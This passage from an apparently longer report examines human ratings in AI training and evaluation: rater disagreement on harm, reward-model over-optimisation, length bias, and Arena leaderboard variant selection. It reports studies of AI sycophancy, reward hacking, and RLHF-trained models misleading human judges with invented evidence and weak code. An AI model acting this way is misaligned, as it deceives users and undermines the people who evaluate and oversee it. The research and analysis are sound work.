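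Refusals probably account for much of the difference. The researchers seem to have counted a flat refusal as a separate level below "not at all harmful". Otherwise, raters would have agreed on about 80% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's answers by chance alone, more than the 64% the paper reports. Flat refusals are usually easy to recognise, so alpha tends to be higher for a model that often refuses. GPT-4o's high figure may therefore mostly show that people can recognise a refusal. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, Van Doren and Ford found that over half of the disagreements were about whether a harmless answer counted as a flat refusal, which has little to do with harm.

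The two papers also give different alphas for what appear to be the same ratings. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, alpha is 0.534 in the first and 0.280 in the second, with no explanation. The researchers may have treated refusals or the distances between levels differently. A developer who required an alpha of at least 0.5 would have accepted the ratings based on the first figure but not the second.

### Clearer policies and trained raters

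Supporters of the standard view can reply that much of this disagreement comes from vague questions. A developer can write a detailed policy, train raters to apply it and test them on examples. Van Doren and Ford used trained raters and a scale with written definitions, and reached an alpha of about 0.80 overall, but Aroyo and colleagues found that their diverse pool of raters disagreed much more than usual.

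There are good reasons to want a policy. A company has to treat similar requests alike, and some questions about harm, such as whether a mixture of chemicals is explosive, have factual answers that an untrained person won't know. A policy can also protect a minority. Trained raters will flag cheerful replies about lynching if the policy lists them as unsafe, even if most of the raters wouldn't have done so on their own.

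However, a policy that doesn't list such replies as harmful will produce just as much agreement, because raters will consistently call them safe, even raters who would otherwise have objected. Aroyo and Welty's complaint about "perfuming the agreement scores" applies here.

The choice of raters can have a similar effect. All the raters in the Appen studies were native speakers of US English, so they probably shared some assumptions. Ford and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender, but the two studies had only 29 raters in total. Men's odds of rating an answer harmful were an estimated 24% lower than women's, but the margin of error, from 51% lower to 19% higher, is too wide to show that gender doesn't matter.

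Quality checks may remove dissenters too. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with the other raters as one sign of unreliability, but they reduced this risk by inspecting each person's answers by hand before excluding anyone.

### Predicting the spread of judgements

Instead of choosing one verdict, a developer can train a model to predict how judgements will be distributed. DICES makes this possible by keeping every rating. For the lynching conversation, 59% of all raters said unsafe, 34% said safe and 8% were unsure. A model can learn from these shares by minimizing

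−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of raters who gave verdict *k* and *q*ₖ is the probability the model predicts for it. The total is lowest when the predictions match the actual shares. If the developer first replaces the ratings with the majority verdict, the same formula pushes the prediction for "unsafe" towards 100%, and the model learns nothing about the disagreement.

Even replacing a yes-or-no answer with a probability can bring a model closer to people's ratings. Li and colleagues tested WildGuard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, on the PluriHarms scores. Its yes-or-no answers differed from people's scores by an average of 40 points out of 100, slightly worse than random guessing at 39. Using the model's probability of harm instead reduced the average error to 36 points.

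They also tried to predict each person's scores separately. They split the 150 requests into 100 examples and 50 test requests, and showed GPT-4.1 the examples with either the average ratings or one person's own ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 25 points with the average ratings and 20 with the person's own. Summarizing someone's values in a written profile worked less well than showing their own ratings, with an error of 23 points.

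Combining predictions for many people could give an estimate of the spread of their ratings, but the researchers measured only the error for individuals. The improvement is clear, but it took 100 ratings from each person, and few projects could collect that many. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person tends to use high or low numbers, rather than what they consider harmful. Zhang and colleagues had only modest success predicting the spread of helpfulness ratings.

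Even if a model predicts how harmlessness ratings would vary between people, the assistant still has to answer or refuse. The developer might have the assistant refuse if at least 20% of people would see serious harm, or give extra weight to the groups most likely to suffer it. A majority vote sets the threshold at 50%, even if nobody chose that number deliberately.

### Telling values from unclear instructions

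Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design. The causes are even harder to separate in PRISM and PluriHarms, which deliberately let people apply their own standards. The distinction matters to developers because better instructions will help if groups understand the question differently, but may only hide the disagreement if their values differ.

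Repeating the question won't reveal a consistent misreading, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests of differential item functioning, a method from educational testing that looks for questions on which two groups differ more than their overall results would predict. For harm ratings, the model could be

log-odds of "unsafe" = strictness of rater *i* + harmfulness of item *j* + *d*ⱼ × (1 if rater *i* belongs to the group, otherwise 0)

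If one group is simply stricter, the strictness terms account for it and *d*ⱼ is close to zero. A large *d*ⱼ means the group reacts differently to that particular item. The lynching conversation might be such an item, but the test wouldn't show whether the other raters missed the reference or understood it and minded less.

Researchers could then interview raters about how they understood the item. They could also give half of each group the original instructions and the other half a clearer version that explains the reference and whether to judge the chatbot's tone as well as its information. If the gap between the groups closes with the clearer version, the original instructions were probably unclear. If it stays the same, a difference in values becomes more likely.

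Such an experiment would need about 270 people in each of its four conditions to reliably detect a gap falling from 34 points to 17 on a single conversation. By comparison, DICES had 23 Black and 25 White raters. Researchers could use fewer people if each person judged many similar conversations.

Clearer instructions could also close the gap by telling people what to answer, since raters may follow a rule they disagree with, particularly if they are paid to apply it. The researchers should therefore ask raters both whether each conversation breaks the policy and whether they personally think it is harmful. If clearer instructions close the gap only on the first question, the groups understand the policy in the same way but still disagree about the harm.

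## What happens when models are trained on ratings

Even when raters often disagree, their ratings can show a developer which of two finished assistants people prefer. Training an assistant on those ratings is riskier. The learned dialogue metrics worked tolerably on ordinary replies but failed when Deriu and colleagues trained a chatbot to score highly on them. The stand-in view predicts that assistants' ratings will similarly keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Researchers have tested this mainly on small models, but in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had failed in a similar way.

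### How training magnifies a small error

Anything that helps a reward model predict raters' choices can raise an answer's score, even if the raters didn't care about it. If thorough answers are usually long, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length. Training then favors the easiest way to raise the score, which in this case is to add words rather than knowledge.

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal end point of training is

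P_new(*y* | *x*) = P_start(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β) / *Z*

where *r* and β are the reward and the strength of the penalty, as before, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A weaker penalty means that small differences in score have larger effects.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst 2% of the time. The reward is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the worst answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula gives these results:

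| Penalty β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Light training improves the assistant because the reward correctly ranks the two common answers, but heavier training makes the assistant worse than it was at the start. The usual test of a metric would not have revealed the problem, because the reward's correlation with quality is 0.82 before training.

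### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this with real people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised an assistant against one small model at a time, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

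They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other was best-of-*n*, in which the assistant writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. They measured how far the assistant had moved from its starting point by

*d* = √KL, where KL = average of log( P_new(*y* | *x*) / P_start(*y* | *x*) ) over the new model's answers

For best-of-*n*, KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4 and picking from 60,000 gives about 3.2. The gold score followed these formulas closely:

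- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With both methods, the gold score starts at 0, rises, and then falls. With best-of-*n*, it peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and is back to 0 at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and is back to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. The small reward model's own score keeps going up even as the gold score falls.

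The researchers found these formulas by trying several, so the formulas describe the pattern without explaining it. But the best-of-*n* formula, which they chose using data up to *n* = 1,000, also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

A larger assistant gained less from training but didn't exploit the reward model more. This is some evidence against Casper and colleagues' worry that this exploitation grows with capability, though the researchers compared only two sizes, both far smaller than today's leading models.

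The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so it measures only how badly the small reward models copied them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out human raters' mistakes. If poor copying were the only problem, a developer could detect the decline by asking people to rate the new answers. The whole result is therefore consistent with the standard view.

Later studies found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubrics. In one medical run, the score used for training climbed to 72%, while a gold score on a difficult set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600.

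Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how much the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their theory, it grows roughly as

gain ∝ √(log *M*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so the gain rises by only about 41%. The reason is that *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and the expected quality of the best answer in a random collection grows very slowly as the collection gets larger.

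The formula fitted the results well, although log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well. The trend also held with added random noise that changed a third of the labels, which supports the standard view that random disagreement between raters is tolerable. However, the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from an existing model, so they didn't test what happens when training produces new kinds of answer.

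The decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing answers by their scores does no harm. Training goes wrong when the reward model overrates something the assistant can easily do more of.

### Longer answers

The best-known example is length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three collections of preferences and checked how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers into bands of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. They also trained models with a reward that ignored content entirely:

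reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a technical website | Generated automatically |
| Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
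| Win rate against the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward that measured only length did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Language models imitating human raters picked the winners, and they may have favoured long answers too.

The judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won 48%. The researchers think the penalty for drifting kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

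Length can also be a sign of a more informative answer, so removing its influence can make a reward model less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Adding artificial comparisons worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

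By 2025, evaluations that correct for length were in wide use, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Correcting for length in training may only shift the problem from length to some other feature. In the 2024 work on DPO and similar methods, a length correction didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Agreeing with the user

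Sycophancy is more harmful than long answers because it can make an assistant confirm a user's mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

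To see whether ratings were responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

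Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much larger change in behaviour. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time, all else being equal, its reward is higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2.4), or about 11. An assistant that used to agree with half of its users' mistakes would then agree with 92% of them. In practice, training usually stops well short of the optimum.

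But the same raters also rewarded truthful answers, and if truth counts as much as agreement, the two effects cancel out. This may be why some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2. They also made a second version of the reward model, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored so that it put more weight on truth. Answers selected with this version were more truthful.

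Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when each outcome should occur. If training is light, an assistant becomes more likely to confirm a mistake when

average reward of agreeing answers > average reward of correcting answers

and less likely when the inequality is reversed. To see how often each case arises, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user was wrong, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-*n* selection made sycophancy more common as *n* grew. On the others it made sycophancy less common, so the same reward model can both correct and encourage the fault.

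The choice of raters may also matter. People who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconceptions in those questions, and so prefer answers that confirm them. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, training on ratings from a product's own users would produce more sycophantic assistants than training on ratings from independent raters.

Newer evidence suggests that raters favor agreement less than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from inappropriate agreement. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable.

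| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena's voters | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Mistaken moral or personal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Community Alignment is a collection of ratings from people in five countries, designed to capture diverse values. When users made mistaken moral claims, its raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred more agreeable ones. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so we can't attribute the gap to the raters alone. Still, the Community Alignment result makes it hard to argue that people in general want an assistant to confirm their errors.

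The small overall gaps aren't entirely reassuring, because training can magnify them, though how much it does so in practice is uncertain. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that deliberately emphasised values likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately only about 3 percentage points more often than models whose rubrics played those values down.

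Ratings may not be the original source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, already shifted towards an answer that the user suggested along with the question, but most of them kept a correct answer when the user merely objected to it. Every later version they could compare with its base model gave up correct answers more often than the base model did.

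This new weakness was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and doesn't learn from comparisons. Training on preferences then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family, so preference training doesn't always make sycophancy worse. Ratings could still be partly responsible, since the example answers may come from assistants that had been trained on ratings. The main tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the largest assistants may behave differently.

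Newer models are still sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profile had this effect without any further training, so better ratings alone might not remove it.

### Answers that convince people without being right

People can fairly easily recognise long or flattering answers once they know to look for them, but a convincing wrong answer is harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged answers from before and after RLHF on tasks where the researchers knew the correct result.

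In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

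| | Reading, task judgements | Reading, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in people's approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's verdicts that were wrong, before → after | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval was nearly all undeserved. With the reward model based on task judgements, the readers' verdicts were less accurate than chance. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its incorrect programs were harder to read but more often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58%.

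This is much stronger evidence for the stand-in view than the gold-model experiments are. A developer who collected fresh ratings from these people would have concluded that the model had improved. Adding more raters wouldn't have helped, because most raters were making the same mistakes.

When the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. However, the programming task rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, not for earning high ratings. The researchers chose this reward because their students mostly relied on simple tests. The models were also small, and three minutes is very little time to check a long passage. The study shows that ordinary training methods can teach models to mislead people,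 but not how often this happens in today's products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar failure. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the effect, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

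The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs data probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

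Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the combined update then passed nearly every test:

- Standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers didn't report sycophancy, but some said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone.
- No test before release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk.

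OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward, which was whether users liked the answers. That made it a poor way to find out whether users liked the answers for bad reasons, a weakness the stand-in view predicts.

The episode also partly supports the standard view, because human judgement caught the problem. Testers had noticed something before release, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. People who spent time with the model and thought about its behaviour were better judges than people who clicked a button after one answer. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release, and block a launch over such problems even when user trials looked good.

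Its explanation is only an early assessment. Neither account gives figures or describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that data caused.

### What helps

Training on ratings can still be useful. In the gold-model experiments, true quality rose before it fell, and raters who had supplied none of InstructGPT's training data still preferred it on new requests. Developers therefore have to keep the early gains without letting quality fall later.

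The simplest precaution is to limit drift, but when Gao and colleagues penalized drift, the gold score at any given distance did not improve. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and a developer has no gold score for deciding when to stop. As a rough guide, the theory of Aouad and colleagues implies that the allowed KL should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

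Fresh ratings help more. If a developer divides the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts an improvement of

*b* × *d* × log *k*

in the final gold score. Going from one round to four adds 1.4*bd*, but the next equal gain requires 16 rounds. The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work that also found diminishing gains. Fresh ratings correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters want, but they can't correct the raters' own mistakes.

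A developer can also target a known fault directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant agrees with a false claim, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. This requires a detector that reliably catches such agreement, and the assistant may learn to exploit the detector too. Another option is to combine several reward models so that a quirk in one has less influence.

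Rewards that a program can check avoid human misjudgement if they check the right thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Where no program can check the result, some human judgement is still needed, either in the ratings or in the rubric.

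### How much of the problem remains

BlenderBot's fixed replies were a total failure that anyone could see after reading two of them. Reward models for assistants still occasionally fail like this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to favour apologies, which the assistant exploited until training collapsed. But a developer will notice such a collapse and start again. The sycophantic GPT-4o could still write code and answer most questions, so its faults were much easier to miss. Assistants that reach the public are therefore more likely to have partial failures, which raters either miss or like.

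To find out how common these are, a laboratory could save copies of a current assistant at several points during training on ratings. It would then score each copy's answers to the same new requests with the reward model, quick ratings from ordinary raters, and verdicts from experts who have enough time and tools to check the answers.

If the reward rises while the quick ratings stall, the problem is the reward model, and fresh ratings should help. If the reward and the quick ratings both rise while the experts' judgments stall, the assistant is learning to please or persuade people without helping them more. If all three rise, the standard view is right, at least for that amount of training. A second assistant, trained only on checkable rewards, would help show which changes come from the ratings.

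The study would have to be fairly large, because the remaining effects are probably smaller than those Wen and colleagues found. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48% in the share of wrong answers that people accept takes about 110 wrong answers from each copy, while detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400. Experts would have to check many more answers than that to find enough wrong ones, since a good assistant is usually right.

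## Public voting leaderboards and the gaps between top models

The best-known public ranking of assistants is on Arena, a website that university researchers launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. Anyone can vote there, and the site has collected more than 9 million votes on text conversations. If the standard view is right, that should be enough to tell the best assistants apart. The stand-in view predicts that votes will distinguish them less and less, because people can no longer see the differences that matter and vote on style instead.

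### From votes to a ranking

Visitors to Arena enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models that Arena chooses, and can keep chatting before they vote. A 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues describes choosing the pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models are usually equally likely to appear, with some adjustments.

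Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, gives less weight to comparisons that come up often, and calculates a margin of error for each score. The 2024 paper uses these margins to define a model's rank:

rank = 1 + number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest plausible score

Two models with overlapping margins of error can share a place, but the current page numbers the models in order, even when two have the same score.

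Arena drops about 10% of votes because too many people sent the same prompt, and under 4% because the voter tried to find out which model was answering, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). To limit vote rigging, it also discards votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

Chiang and colleagues found that voters agreed with graduate students 73% to 83% of the time, but the two groups would often have agreed by chance. Every comparison was between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76% to 81% of the time, and the students, who spent three to five minutes on each comparison, preferred it 83% to 89% of the time. If we ignore ties, chance agreement was 67% to 75%, and kappa between voters and students was between −0.07 and 0.42. The students' kappas with each other were 0.16 and 0.51. The votes clearly identified the better model overall,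 but a single vote was a poor guide to what a careful reader would choose.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A 7-point lead means winning 51.0% of comparisons. Only 34 points separated the top 15 models, so the first would beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time. Ranks 5 to 12 covered only 9 points.

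The margins of error are about as large as many of the gaps between top models. In early September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 ± 4 from 72,099. With margins like these, two models have to differ by 6 or 7 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. When Gemini 4 Carbon first appeared in mid-November, 4 points ahead of Argon, IT之家 called it a tie for first place.

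All of the top 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard come from Google, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined in September but wasn't in the top 15. Arena describes this leaderboard as a test of everyday chat, and a model can be excellent at difficult work without being the one people most enjoy chatting with.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Its customers include laboratories that Arena ranks. That doesn't show that Arena favours them, but it makes outside checks of the ranking more important.

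### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which quickly reached second place on the leaderboard. Users who tried it were puzzled because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. The version on the leaderboard was different from the one they could download.

On April 8, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version, and promised to change its rules.

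The technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd by April 12, and that many of the score differences were small. The change in win rate was therefore probably less dramatic than a drop of 30 places suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the standard model 15th of 101 at release on an index that combines many tests. So Maverick was a reasonably strong model, and its special version was much better at winning votes.

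This is milder than what happened when Deriu and colleagues trained BlenderBot against a metric, because people still liked their conversations with the special Maverick. It may have been the better model for someone who wanted a pleasant chatbot. But anyone who used the ranking to choose a model for their own product would have received a different model from the one that was ranked.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

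Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Maverick was part of a wider pattern. They analysed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out. Google had tested 10 between January and March. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Companies could see each variant's score and publish only the best. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

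Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical. If *N* variants have scores spread around an average with standard deviation σ, the best is expected to beat the average by

*c* × σ

where *c* depends only on *N*. For scores that follow a normal distribution, it is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.5 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

If a company submits 50 copies of one model, and each gets 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the highest score will be about 14 points too high. Arena's reply calculated a similar advantage of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Arena also pointed out that the advantage disappears as new people vote on the published model.

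Real variants also differ in quality, so the gain is larger and partly genuine. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the votes add random errors with the same standard deviation. The best observed score will be about 28 points above average, half from quality and half from luck. New votes on that variant will remove the 14 points of luck but leave the other 14, because Arena's voters do prefer it to the average variant, whether or not it is more useful.

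The dispute over the size of the effect is mostly about the standard deviation of the variants' scores. One part of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. These gains imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, respectively. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the standard deviation arbitrarily, and the inconsistency between the reported gains is a good reason not to rely on either.

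The researchers also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, but a company still benefits if it can publish whichever copy scored higher. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

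### Unequal data and Arena's new rules

Companies also learn from Arena what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Arena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. But the 29.7% excludes fully open-source models, which the researchers counted separately at 8.9%. The two categories total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

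Arena data is useful partly because the same prompts recur. Of the prompts sent in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard and MMLU. In ArenaHard, a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

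| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that no person had voted on any of these answers. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data. USR's correlation with human ratings broke down in the same way when a model was trained to score well on USR. The gain could also be partly real, since a model trained on people's requests should get better at answering them. The flat MMLU scores show only that the model didn't learn more facts.

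Singh and colleagues made five demands. Arena has met some of them:

- **Publishing every result.** Arena still lets companies test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if the company tested it anonymously first, until enough new votes arrive after release.
- **Limiting the number of variants.** The rules mention only the system's capacity.
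- **Retiring models fairly and openly.** The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. It now keeps a public list, but hasn't promised to retire equal shares of open and proprietary models.
- **Showing models equally often.** Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of the rules from April, allowed new and leading models to appear more often. The later version no longer gives this example, but still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

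Arena also tightened its rules after the Maverick episode. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. LMArena's old *Chatbot Arena Policy* let companies receive up to 20% of the votes from their private tests. The current rules still provide conversation data from these tests, without stating a limit. So a company can no longer openly publish a score for one model and release another, as Meta did, but it can still test many variants and release the one voters prefer.

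### Correcting for style

Long answers with headings and bullet points tend to win votes, and Arena has tried to separate this effect from the quality of the content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model in August 2024: length, and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula is

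P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + γ*z*)))

*z* = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores and γ is the effect of length. The analyst estimates all three together from the votes. Dividing the length difference by the total length makes 40 words against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a tiny one.

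Voters compare the same two models many times, and sometimes one model writes more than usual. If it wins more often when it does, γ is positive, and its score no longer includes credit for the votes that length explains. Length mattered far more than formatting. With all four corrections, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

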